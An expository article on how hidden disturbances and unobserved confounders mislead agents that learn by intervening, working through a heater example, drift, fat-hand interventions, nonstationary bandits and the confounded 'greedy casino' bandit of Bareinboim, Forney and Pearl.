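# Hidden disturbances and unobserved confounders: how agents that learn by intervening detect them, miss them and adapt

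## Hidden disturbances, confounders and interventions

A hidden disturbance is an influence on a system that an agent can neither observe nor set, and that shifts one or more of the quantities the agent measures. The agent may be a chemist, a team running a clinical trial, a robot, or a program built on a language model. It intervenes on the system and records the results to work out what causes what. One of the oldest lessons of causal inference is that experiments can settle questions that passive observation cannot, but hidden disturbances invalidate some of an experiment's conclusions and leave others intact. Identifying which conclusions still hold requires a few exact terms.

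### The structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that calculate each variable's value from its direct causes and outside influences. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses the standard definition by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has four parts: the endogenous variables, whose values the equations determine; the exogenous variables, which the model does not explain; the equations; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. All the randomness comes from this distribution, because the equations determine every endogenous variable once the exogenous variables have their values.

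Whether a variable is hidden depends on the observer. A patient's DNA may affect how well a drug works, and Bareinboim and colleagues point out that one physician may have access to it while another does not. The two physicians then need different models of the same clinic.

A small system shows how the parts fit together. The agent sets A, and it can read B, C and Y but not H:

- A = a
- B = 5 + 2A + H
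- C = 20 + H
- Y = 10 + 3B + C

H is −4 or +4 with equal probability and is redrawn for each trial. For example, A could be a heater setting, B the temperature of a reaction vessel, C the temperature of a storage tank across the room, Y the yield, and H the weather, which warms or cools the vessel and tank together.

Suppose the agent sets a = 10 and H is +4. Then B = 5 + 20 + 4 = 29, C = 24, and Y = 10 + 87 + 24 = 121. If H is −4 instead, the same setting gives B = 21, C = 16 and Y = 89, a yield 32 lower.

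Substituting the equations into one another gives Y = 45 + 6A + 4H. The total effect of A on Y is 6, because each unit of A adds 2 to B and each unit of B adds 3 to Y. A has no effect on C, because it appears neither in C's equation nor in anything upstream of C. Each unit of H adds 3 to Y through B and 1 through C.

Researchers usually draw such a model as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here A → B, B → Y and C → Y. H usually has no node. A dashed two-headed edge between B and C shows that some unobserved influence enters the equations for both.

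### Hard and shift interventions

An intervention changes one equation in a causal model and leaves the rest alone. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), forces a variable to a value and cuts it off from its usual causes. A shift intervention changes the variable's base level while its usual causes keep acting on it. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) compares the two for linear systems, where X is ordinarily a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. A hard intervention replaces the whole sum with a chosen value Z, while a shift intervention adds Z to the sum.

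Medicine uses both kinds of intervention. A trial can put every patient on the same dose, or it can raise each patient's usual dose by a fixed amount, the example in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025). In the second case, whatever made one patient's dose higher than another's still does so. Shifts are also common in biology, where an inhibitor or enhancer lowers or raises the amount of a molecule in a cell without taking over its regulation. *PerturbPFN* (2026), a study of how to model drug perturbations, represents these effects as additive shifts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use shifts in *CausaLab*, a simulated laboratory for testing language-model agents. When an agent asks to set a variable to v, the simulator replaces only the base term of that variable's equation with v.

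The distinction makes no difference for A, which has no causes in the model to cut, but it matters a good deal for B. Suppose the agent could also act on B directly, with a held at 10.

| Intervention | H | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on B | −4 | 21 | 16 | 89 |
| None on B | +4 | 29 | 24 | 121 |
| Shift: base of B raised from 5 to 9 | −4 | 25 | 16 | 101 |
| Shift: base of B raised from 5 to 9 | +4 | 33 | 24 | 133 |
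| Hard: do(B = 30) | −4 | 30 | 16 | 116 |
| Hard: do(B = 30) | +4 | 30 | 24 | 124 |

The shift adds 12 to Y and leaves the gap in Y between the two values of H at 32. The hard intervention reduces the gap to 8, because it blocks H's effect through B and leaves only its effect through C. An agent that mistakes one kind of intervention for the other will misread its results.

### Noise on one variable, confounding between several

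Some outside influences only add noise. If H entered only the equation for C, the yield would vary more and the agent would need more trials, but the relation between B and Y would not change. In a Markovian model, the exogenous variables are independent of one another and each affects exactly one endogenous variable. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* notes that such a model rules out hidden confounding. Semi-Markovian models allow the exogenous variables to be correlated, and according to *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification*, these correlations can represent unmeasured common causes.

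An unobserved confounder is a hidden variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two are associated for a reason other than one causing the other. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary study in which people with healthy gums own more bookshelves. Bookshelves do nothing for gums, but wealth and education lead people both to own books and to see a dentist. A larger sample would only make the estimate of this misleading association more precise.

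Confounding can even reverse the apparent order of two treatments. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the learner cannot see a patient's age, which is scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 only if it is below 0.4 − Δ, so treatment 0 is better for any positive Δ. With Δ = 0.2, nobody on treatment 0 in the clinic's records recovers, since all of those patients are old, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 do. If each treatment were given regardless of age, the recovery rates would be 40% for treatment 0 and 20% for treatment 1. The rates in the clinic's records describe P(Y | X), the outcome among those who happened to get X, while the 40% and 20% rates describe P(Y | do(X)), the outcome when someone imposes X.

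In linear systems, there is a formula for the bias that a hidden variable causes. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) considers an outcome y = βx + δz + ε, where β is the effect to be estimated, z is hidden and ε is noise. Fitting a line to x and y alone gives, on average, β plus δ times the slope of z on x. The extra term, called omitted-variable bias, is zero if z does not affect the outcome (δ = 0) or does not vary with x, and it has no upper limit.

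In the heater system, H has no connection with A, so it only adds noise to estimates of the effect of A on Y. But it confounds the effect of B on Y, because it moves B and also moves Y through C, a route that does not pass through B. H also makes B and C rise and fall together, though neither causes the other.

### Why randomising an action removes confounding

The agent can remove the bias by choosing x with a coin toss. Nothing hidden can then influence the choice, so the slope of z on x in the bias formula is zero on average, and so is the bias. This works even if the agent doesn't measure z or suspect that it exists.

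Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, make this point using potential outcomes. Each patient has one outcome that would follow treatment and another that would follow no treatment, and the model treats both as fixed before treatment is assigned. Randomisation makes the assignment independent of everything that precedes it, including these two potential outcomes. On average, the treated group therefore shows how everyone would do under treatment, and the untreated group shows how everyone would do without it. In the heater system, an agent that chooses a at random and compares average yields across its settings will find, with enough trials, an effect of 6 per unit. This would hold even if H had a nonzero average, because that average would be the same at every setting and cancel in the comparison.

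An intervention must be independent of other influences on the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as an appropriately exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action. A lottery can therefore supply an intervention, while a deliberate act may fail to qualify as one. A clean intervention is one that changes only its target and is independent of every hidden influence on the outcome.

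So an agent that experiments might seem to have nothing to fear from hidden variables. There are three reasons why it does.

Randomising a variable removes confounding only from estimates of that variable's effects. If an agent sets A by coin toss, it can estimate the effect of A on B, C and Y. An agent that wants to learn the mechanism also needs to know how B affects Y, and randomising A does not by itself reveal this because H still affects both B and Y.

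Randomisation's guarantee also concerns averages, and agents often have few trials. Greenland and Robins distinguish the mechanism that assigns treatments from the assignment it produces. If the treated group turns out older than the untreated one, the comparison of their death rates is confounded, even if a fair coin decided who was treated. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* retells Greenland's extreme case, a trial with two patients and one coin toss. One patient gets the treatment and does better, but the toss does nothing to rule out that this patient would have done better anyway. Larger groups make a serious imbalance less probable, and confidence limits based on the randomisation allow for the imbalance that remains. This approach works well for a trial with thousands of patients, but much less well for an agent that can make only a dozen interventions.

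Finally, the action may not be as independent as the agent supposes. Lange and Kording give the example of someone who flips a light switch at an arbitrary moment, sees the light come on, and can therefore dismiss the idea that a timer was responsible. They concede that the environment could still be influencing the person's choices, and that this worry is mathematically sound, but they think it reasonable to treat such environments as rare. That seems right for people and light switches, but less obviously so for an agent whose choices follow from what it has just observed.

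### What makes a disturbance hard

Two disturbances of the same average size can pose very different problems. Four properties account for most of the difference.

One is how long a value lasts. In the heater system H changes at every trial, so averaging reduces its effect. It shifts a single yield by 16 up or down, but it typically shifts the mean of n yields by about 16/√n. If H had stayed at +4 for the whole session, the agent would have measured Y = 61 + 6A. It would have had the effect of A right but the base level wrong by 16, and repeating the trials would not have revealed the error until the weather changed. Disturbances that last for several trials and then switch fall between these cases. Trials run close together share the same value and are easy to compare, but if the switch coincides with a change in the agent's settings, its effect looks like the effect of the action.

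A disturbance that depends on the agent's action is worse, because averaging over more trials does not remove the error. The average yield at setting a is 45 + 6a plus four times the average of H at that setting. If higher settings made warm weather more likely, so that H averaged a/10, the agent would measure an effect of 6.4 instead of 6, however many trials it ran. A hidden cause may influence the choice of action, as age did in the clinic, or the action itself may set off the disturbance, as when opening a chamber to adjust the heater lets in a draught. A disturbance that changes after every intervention does not cause this error if each new value is drawn independently of the action, as in the laboratory of Yang and colleagues.

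The effect of a disturbance also depends on which variables it enters. If H entered only C, it would move the yield by 4 in either direction; if it entered only B, by 12. Because it enters both, it moves the yield by 16 and also confounds B with Y. The size of the effect on the yield is a poor guide to how much H disturbs the other variables, because its effects through B and C can cancel. If H raised B by one unit and lowered C by three, the yield would not change, and an agent that recorded only A and Y would see no sign of the disturbance even though B and C were changing.

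The last property, size, matters only relative to the agent's own interventions. Raising a by 1 changes the yield by 6, while a switch between the two values of H changes it by 32. Raising a by 10 changes the yield by 60. With n trials at each of two settings, the typical error in the measured difference is 16√(2/n). Reducing that error to a third of the effect takes 128 trials per setting when the settings are one unit apart, but only 2 when they are ten units apart. Larger interventions are therefore the easiest protection against noise, as long as the equipment permits them and the equations still hold at those settings.

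### Three tasks for the agent

An agent facing a hidden disturbance has to notice it, learn the mechanism in spite of it, and act well under it.

To detect a hidden disturbance, an agent starts with residuals, the differences between the values it observes and the values its equations predict. If it expects a yield of 105 at a = 10 but observes 121, the residual is 16, and the agent must decide whether its equation is wrong or something outside the equation has changed.

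Learning the mechanism means finding the true causal graph and equations, which takes more than predicting the outcome. The formula Y = 45 + 6A predicts the average yield at every setting but leaves out B and C. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it under the stated assumptions. Sometimes the graph is not identifiable, and the agent can at best find an equivalence class, the set of graphs that fit such data equally well.

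The agent cannot always wait for either before acting. If it needs a yield near 105, setting a = 10 gives that yield on average but misses it by 16 every time. The agent can try to estimate the current value of H and correct for it, or look for an invariant policy, one that keeps working when the disturbance changes.

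## How a hidden disturbance misleads an agent that intervenes

Philosophers and statisticians have set out the conditions an action must meet before its results count as evidence about a single cause. Most experiments that go wrong break one of these conditions, so the conditions can serve as a checklist for diagnosing them.

### Conditions for a clean intervention

The philosopher James Woodward defines an intervention on X in relation to a second variable Y, the one X may or may not affect. Write I for whatever sets X, such as the agent's hand on a dial. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, Woodward's conditions are:

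- I is the only cause of X, so it overrides X's usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from X to Y.

A freely chosen intervention can violate these conditions. An experimenter might read the atmospheric pressure and then set a barometer's needle by hand to match it. The needle would still predict storms without causing them, because the pressure affects both the experimenter's choice and whether a storm comes.

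Eberhardt and Scheines's *Interventions and Causal Inference* requires an intervention to be uncaused and to act directly on X alone, but does not require it to override X's usual causes. Shift interventions therefore qualify, but they leave any confounding of X in place. In the heater system with a held at 10, a line fitted to B and Y has a slope of 4 when the agent leaves B alone, although the true effect is 3. If the agent adds 4 to the base of B in half of its trials, the slope falls only to 3.8. To get 3, the agent must compare the change in yield with the size of its shift (12 units of yield for a shift of 4), because the weather affects B but not the shift.

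### Too few trials

Suppose the agent runs one trial at a = 10 and another at a = 12, and the weather happens to turn from cold to warm in between.

| | a = 10, H = −4 | a = 12, H = +4 | Inferred slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 21 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 16 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 89 | 133 | 22 | 6 |

The agent wrongly concludes that the heater warms the storage tank, so it draws an arrow from A to C. It also expects a yield of 309 at a = 20, where the true average is 165. It cannot detect these errors from its data, because a straight line always fits two points with zero residuals.

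The error in each slope is the change in H, times H's effect on that variable, divided by the change in a. For the yield this is 8 × 4 / 2 = 16, which turns 6 into 22. The agent could have drawn any of four equally likely weather sequences:

| H in the two trials | Slope of B | Slope of C | Slope of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| +4, +4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| −4, +4 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| +4, −4 | −2 | −4 | −10 |

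In the last case, the heater seems to cool the vessel. The four results average exactly 2, 0 and 6, so the method is unbiased. But an agent that runs the experiment once gets only one row.

Here an assumption about the data fails. Eberhardt and Scheines prove their results for experiments that reveal the relations true of the whole population, and they set sampling variation aside. The agent's action still meets all the conditions on an intervention, since neither it nor H affected the other.

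More trials shrink the spurious slope of C, which is typically 2.8 with one trial per setting and 0.5 with 32. But they also make it more likely that C differs at least slightly between the two settings. C differs half the time with one trial per setting, and its averages differ about three quarters of the time with five. An agent that draws an arrow for every nonzero difference will therefore draw this false one more often as its data accumulate. It has to check whether the difference is larger than the noise would produce, and it can't estimate the noise from a single trial at each setting.

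### Drift that follows the order of the trials

Now the weather warms steadily instead of fluctuating. H starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 per trial, while the agent raises the dial setting a by 1 per trial.

| Trial | a | H | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 105 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 | 113 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 30 | 21 | 121 |

The estimated slope of B is 2.5, and it would still be 2.5 after three hundred trials. C again appears to respond to the heater, by 0.5 per unit, and the estimated slope of Y is 8 instead of 6. This is omitted-variable bias again, because H rises by 0.5 for each unit of a. The points lie exactly on a line, as they did with two trials, but here they stay on it however far the agent extends the sweep.

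The agent and the weather did not influence each other. The agent could have written its schedule weeks before, and the weather happened to warm as the scheduled values rose. The encyclopedia's discussion covers this case by requiring that an intervention not be correlated with any other cause of the outcome. A schedule that rises as the weather warms fails that requirement, whereas a random order would usually come close to meeting it.

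Drift of some kind is common. In *Adaptive A/B Testing under Nonstationary Dynamics using State-Space Models*, Shao, Wei and Wang (2026) observe that online experiments rarely run in stable conditions, because seasons change, companies launch features and the mix of users shifts. In *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sahu and Wells (2026) note that cancer cells grow resistant to an immunotherapy and that the noise in a quantum processor changes over time.

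In the heater example, the weather moves the yield by the same amount at every setting, so the effect of A remains 6 and the agent only has to measure it. In some of the other examples, such as a drug that loses its force, the effect itself changes. Sahu and Wells point out that a treatment can then have a positive average effect over an experiment but no benefit, or even a harmful effect, by the end. Old observations make the estimate more precise, but they also pull it towards conditions that no longer hold. *Nonstationary Experimental Design Under Structured Trends* warns that designs that assume stable conditions can be misleading for such problems.

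### Actions that touch more than their target

Suppose the agent wants to know how the vessel's temperature affects the yield. It heats the vessel by pumping hot water around it, and the return pipe runs past the storage tank. Each degree added to the vessel warms the tank by half a degree. The agent measures an effect of 3.5 instead of 3, because warming the tank adds 0.5 to the yield.

Eberhardt and Scheines call an intervention that moves two variables together "fat-hand", and they warn that their results do not hold for such interventions in general. A fat-hand intervention breaks the condition that I must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. In the encyclopedia's example, giving patients a drug can speed their recovery through the placebo effect even if the drug itself does nothing. Random assignment does not help, because the pipe warms the tank on every trial, however the temperature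 was chosen. An agent that records C may also draw an arrow from B to C, even though the pumping warmed the tank and heating the vessel in some other way would not affect it.

If the agent will always heat the vessel with this pump, it can correctly use 3.5 to choose a temperature. But that value is wrong for the equation that links B to Y, and it will mislead anyone who heats the vessel differently.

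A related problem arises when the target is not really one variable. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who try to prevent heart disease by controlling total cholesterol, unaware that it has two components with opposite effects. HDL protects the heart and LDL harms it. In their made-up figures, the risks are:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
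|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In an example from Spirtes and Scheines, a drug that brings total cholesterol to medium by raising HDL and lowering LDL leaves patients with a 10% risk, while one that reaches the same total by lowering HDL and raising LDL leaves them with an 80% risk. Given their figures for how common each level is, the risk in the whole population is about 48%, so setting total cholesterol to medium may help a great deal or do serious harm. A randomised trial of either drug would give a clear answer, with no sign that it depended on how the drug worked. A second team testing the other drug would fail to replicate the result. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that this may explain some real failures of replication and some disagreements between experiments and observational studies.

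They call such a manipulation ambiguous. The usual theory assumes that how an experimenter sets a variable does not matter. Here it does, so the possible answers are the full range from 10% to 80%, a weighting of the possibilities, or "can't tell". The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. If the risk of heart disease depended only on the total, every way of reaching a medium total would have the same effect on it, though not on another disease that depended on HDL alone.

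The heater agent would make the same mistake if it had a single gauge showing the sum of the two temperatures. Raising the total by 4 adds 12 to the yield if the heat goes into the vessel, but only 4 if it goes into the tank.

### Chasing the best option while conditions change

Many agents choose their settings as they go, trying several options and then spending more trials on whichever looks best. The standard model of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. In each round the agent picks one option, or "arm", and sees only that arm's reward. A popular rule called Thompson sampling picks each arm with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best, given the data so far.

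Suppose the heater agent compares a = 10 with a = 11 and revises its plan once a day. The higher setting yields 6 more in any weather. On the first day, which is warm, the agent divides its trials equally between the two settings and sees the advantage. It therefore uses the higher setting in 18 of its 20 trials on the second day, but the weather turns cold.

| | Trials at a = 10 | Average yield | Trials at a = 11 | Average yield |
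|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, warm | 10 | 121 | 10 | 127 |
| Day 2, cold | 2 | 89 | 18 | 95 |
| Both days | 12 | 115.7 | 28 | 106.4 |

The better setting was ahead on both days but is 9 behind overall, because most of its trials fell on the cold day. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. If the agent trusts the overall averages, it will switch to a = 10. If the third day is then warm and the agent runs 18 of that day's 20 trials at a = 10, the false gap will widen to 11.

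*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing experiment in which this happened. A marketer compared an existing message, A, with a new one, B, using Thompson sampling to show the worse message less often. After day 8 the algorithm sent most visitors to A. On day 14 a statistical test found no significant difference, partly because so few people had seen B. The marketer then checked the daily averages and saw that B had done better on most days.

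Each trial in the heater example was an intervention, and comparing trials within either day is sound. Pooling the two days makes the comparison misleading, because the agent's preferences and the weather both changed between them. The agent's choices were no longer exogenous, because earlier results determined the later ones. The agent never sensed the weather in this example, but a further problem arises when an agent's choices respond to the hidden cause itself.

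Fiez and colleagues note that adaptive data collection biases an arm's running average even when nothing drifts. An arm that starts with bad luck gets fewer trials afterwards, so the bad luck has less chance to average out.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. In several marketing experiments that assigned visitors evenly at random, Fiez and colleagues found that the performance of every message changed considerably from day to day, while the gaps between messages were steadier. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) predicts that real effects will change smoothly and keep the same sign, and reports that bandits then generally choose the best arm. But a steady gap is not enough to protect an agent that relies on running averages. The agent in the heater example was misled even though the gap was exactly 6 throughout.

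#### Qin and Russo's model

Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, model this problem formally. In each round, an agent picks one of k arms and receives a noisy reward, which also depends on a "context" that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather or the day of the week. At the end, the agent must choose a single arm to use from then on. Qin and Russo judge that choice by the arm's average reward across a known mix of contexts.

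*On Adaptivity and Confounding in Contextual Bandit Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2022) uses as its main example a retailer that spends a week looking for the most profitable price. Demand differs by day, so the best price on Monday may not be the best for the week. The retailer wants one price, partly because customers might exploit predictable changes.

They also state precisely how the data are confounded. For a round picked at random from the experiment's log, the arm chosen is independent of what each arm would have earned, given the context. Without conditioning on the context, this independence fails because the mix of arms and the mix of contexts changed together over the week.

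Qin and Russo simulated a pricing experiment with 100 customers on each of seven days. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignored the day, could not identify the best price even after the whole week. The same algorithm succeeded when they shuffled the days so that every part of the experiment contained a similar mix. In both cases, they analyzed the final data correctly, taking the day into account. The algorithm therefore failed because it had gathered too little information about some prices for any later analysis to identify the best one.

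Suppose price 1 earns 5 on both days of a two-day experiment, while price 2 earns 3 on the first day and 9 on the second. Price 2 is better, averaging 6 against 5. An agent that tries both on the first morning sees 5 against 3 and settles on price 1. On the second day price 1 still earns 5, so the agent has no reason to try price 2 again and never sees the 9. Qin and Russo prove that, in a two-day problem of this kind, the expected loss from the final choice of ordinary Thompson sampling stays above a fixed positive amount however many rounds the experiment has.

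Their alternative, deconfounded Thompson sampling, uses the recorded contexts to estimate each arm's average over the whole target mix, and picks each arm with the probability that its average is the best. The current context does not affect the choice. On Monday, the estimates for the rest of the week are still uncertain, so the algorithm keeps trying any price that might turn out best overall.

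An agent that takes account of the context can still fail. Qin and Russo also tested a version of the upper confidence bound rule, which picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, and it failed even though it estimated the weekly averages correctly. In a two-day problem without noise, suppose the agent is more uncertain about arm 2 than about arm 1, so it tries arm 2 first. It then knows arm 2's exact first-day reward, but it is still so uncertain about the second day that its estimate of arm 2's average has a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the untried arm 1. If the first result was above average, arm 2 keeps the higher optimistic estimate. The agent then repeats arm 2 all day, which teaches it nothing new, and never finds out what arm 1 would have earned on the first day. Thompson sampling avoids this because it chooses at random among arms that might be best.

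For deconfounded Thompson sampling, Qin and Russo prove that the expected loss from the final choice is at most

√(2 ι k log k / P)

where ι is roughly constant when single observations are noisy. P is the attainable precision: how precisely the agent could have known an arm's average if it had tried that arm in every round. In one of their illustrations P reaches 700 by the end of the week whether the days come in order or shuffled. With shuffled days it grows steadily, but with days in order it jumps each time a new day begins, because nobody can learn about Saturday's customers before Saturday.

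The method needs a recorded context. When the disturbance is truly hidden, the agent can use the time of each trial as the context, but it must start with assumptions about how quickly conditions change. The model also excludes disturbances that the agent's own actions cause.

#### The cost of keeping up with a changing effect

Qin and Russo's agent looks for one choice that is good on average. An agent that needs to know an option's current effect has to keep trying that option, even if this means giving up some reward. An agent that seeks only reward stops trying an option once it looks inferior, so its information about that option goes out of date.

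Sahu and Wells calculate the cost for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose there are K options, the agent wants intervals no wider than w for all the current effects, and no option's average reward can change by more than L over the experiment, at a limited rate. The extra reward it must give up, ignoring logarithmic factors, is of order

(K / w²)(1 + L / w)

Halving the width of the intervals takes four times as many trials without drift, and eight times as many when drift dominates. Even if the same option is best throughout, the agent must keep running these trials on options that all its evidence suggests are worse.

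### Which errors more data removes

The errors from too few trials shrink as the agent runs more trials. Suppose the agent raises a by 1 each trial and H is randomly −4 or +4. The measured slope of the yield is on average the true value, 6, with a typical error of 1.8 after 10 trials, 0.6 after 20 and 0.2 after 40.

With the steady warming of 0.5 per trial, the random errors shrink as before, but the estimated slope centres on 8. Extra trials therefore make the agent more confident in a wrong answer. After 20 trials, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.8 to 9.2, which excludes the true value.

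More trials of the same kind do not correct the error from a fat hand either, because the leaking pipe adds 0.5 to the measured effect every time. They also do not help an agent that has stopped trying the better option. Lange and Kording argue that confounding calls for qualitatively different data, which can mean experiments for a system that only observes. An agent that already experiments may need a different kind of experiment.

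If the slope of the false arrow from A to C fades towards zero as trials accumulate, the arrow was probably noise. If the slope stays at 0.5, the heater may really warm the tank, or the weather may have warmed as the dial was turned up. Repeating the same sweep under the same drift will not distinguish these two explanations.

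## When the agent's own choices depend on the hidden cause

In the heater examples, the weather never influenced which setting the agent chose. Often, though, a hidden condition affects both the choice and its outcome. For example, a doctor may prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthy patients, who are better nourished and would have recovered without it. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl study agents in this position in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015). Randomising such an agent's choices still gives a correct estimate of each option's average effect, but an agent that acts on that estimate can do much worse than one that first notes which option it was about to choose.

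### The greedy casino

Their example is an imaginary casino with two new slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has discovered that two facts together predict which machine a gambler will play: whether the gambler is drunk, and whether a machine's lights are blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other. Gamblers don't know that either fact affects them. The machines can sense drunkenness, and the casino sets the chances of winning accordingly:

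| Hidden state | Natural choice | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

In every state, gamblers are drawn to the worse machine. Whether they play M1 or M2, those who follow their instinct win 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, which averages 15%.

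The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the casino floor and pay them to play a machine chosen at random. M1 then pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% of the time, and so does M2. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win only half as often as the law requires.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl also tried standard bandit algorithms on the machines, including Thompson sampling. None picked the better machine more often than chance, because the two machines pay out at the same average rate. Watching ordinary gamblers doesn't help either, since they win 15% of the time on both.

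But a player can win more often by always going against instinct. That player wins 50% of the time when sober and 40% when drunk, or 45% overall. Someone who could see the hidden state could do no better, because this player already uses the better machine in every row of the table.

### The regret decision criterion

A standard bandit algorithm looks for the action with the highest average reward when someone imposes it. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose a different rule, the regret decision criterion, which chooses

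argmax over a of E[Y_a | X = x]

Here x is the action the agent intends, a is the action it takes, and Y_a is the reward that a would bring. The average covers only times when the agent intends x. For a gambler who intends to play M1, the average reward is 15% for M1 and 45% for M2, so the gambler should switch.

If a and x are the same, the agent is simply doing what it would have done anyway, so records of ordinary play supply the answer. If they differ, the records contain no examples. With only two machines, however, the missing number follows from the inspectors' results. Half of the gamblers they assigned to M2 would have chosen it anyway, and half would have chosen M1:

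30% = ½ × 15% + ½ × E[Y_M2 | X = M1]

The unknown term must be 45%. Anyone with both sets of results could calculate this without seeing the payout table or recording the gamblers' intentions, as long as both sets describe the same population of gamblers. With three machines the method fails, because each of the inspectors' averages would contain two unknown terms. The general solution is to randomise within each intention. The experimenter stops players just before they act, records which machine they were about to play, and then assigns them a machine at random.

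The inspectors' figure of 30% is a correct average over two groups of players. Those whose assigned machine happened to match the one they intended to play won 15% of the time, and the rest won 45%. A player's intention carries information about the hidden state, but the inspectors did not record it, so they could not tell the groups apart. Testing more gamblers would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not reveal the two separate rates.

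### Causal Thompson sampling

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl built the criterion into a version of Thompson sampling for two machines. It works as follows:

1. Before the first trial, use records of ordinary play to estimate the payout from following instinct on each machine.
2. On each trial, note the machine the player is about to choose.
3. For players with that intention, compare the estimated payout of the intended machine with that of the other one.
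4. Give the machine with the higher estimate a weight of 1, and give the other a weight of 1 minus the difference. With estimates of 45% and 15%, the weights are 1 and 0.7.
5. For each machine, draw a plausible payout at random, based on its wins and losses among players with that intention. Multiply each draw by the machine's weight and play the machine with the higher result.
6. Record the win or loss under that combination of intention and machine.

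Because of the first step, the algorithm only has to learn what happens when players go against instinct. The weights make it settle sooner on the machine that is ahead. The justification for this shortcut is its performance in simulations.

They compared this algorithm with standard Thompson sampling, which ignores the intention, and with an algorithm that treated the intention as an observed context but did not use the records of ordinary play. They measured regret, which is how many fewer wins an algorithm gets than a player who can see the hidden state.

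They also tested a second set of payouts, called "paradoxical switching". Gamblers who follow instinct win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, but in a randomised trial M2 does slightly better, winning 37.5% of the time against 35% for M1. Going against instinct is again best, because gamblers drawn to M1 win 60% of the time on M2, and those drawn to M2 win 30% on M1.

| Average regret after 1,000 trials | Greedy casino | Paradoxical switching |
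|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Intention used as context | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The first figure is close to what would be expected from the payout table. A player who wins 30% of the time instead of 45% should win 150 fewer times in 1,000 trials.

### Is the intention just another context?

In NIPS's published reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, one reviewer argues that if the agent's intention can be measured, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees some information before each choice. The reviewer also asks why the contextual algorithm had no access to the records of ordinary play, since with them it should have done at least as well as the new method.

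The simulations largely support this objection. In the casino, using the intention as context recovers about 139 of the 150 lost wins, and the records and weights together recover only about 10 more. The reply agrees that contextual algorithms can solve the problem and calls this "the essence of what we are proposing". It describes the contribution as distinguishing the intended action from the executed one and using easily collected records to give the algorithm a head start.

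In their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues add that an intention differs from an ordinary context such as a patient's age, which is the same whether or not anyone intervenes. An intended action exists only if the agent's natural decision process runs. A randomised trial normally bypasses that process, so the experimenter has to let the agent decide, interrupt it and record the decision.

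This difference is in how to collect the data, so it doesn't refute the reviewer's point about the algorithm. But the causal analysis explains why old records are useful even if nobody wrote down an intention. In ordinary play, gamblers played the machine they intended to play, so the missing intention can be filled in from the choice. An algorithm that treated the intention as just another column of data would have no basis for doing this.

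### When the intention is worth recording

Another reviewer questioned how general the method is. In both simulated examples the best strategy is always to go against instinct, so an ordinary bandit could do well by choosing between "follow" and "defy" instead of between M1 and M2. The reviewer asked what would happen if the intention were irrelevant.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that can use the agent's intention is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, because the policies that can use the intention include those that ignore it. If no hidden variable affects both the choice and the outcome, the two perform equally well. But an agent that uses the intention must estimate more averages. With ten options, it must estimate 100, one for each pair of intended and actual choices, instead of ten.

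Even with a hidden confounder, the best choice may not depend on the intention. In the clinic where physicians can see patients' ages and the learner cannot, physicians intend treatment 0 only for patients too old to recover under either treatment. Among patients for whom they intend treatment 1, 50% would recover under treatment 0 and 25% under treatment 1 (with Δ = 0.2, as before). The physician's intention predicts recovery well, but treatment 0 is never the worse option, so a randomised trial is enough for the learner to find the best choice.

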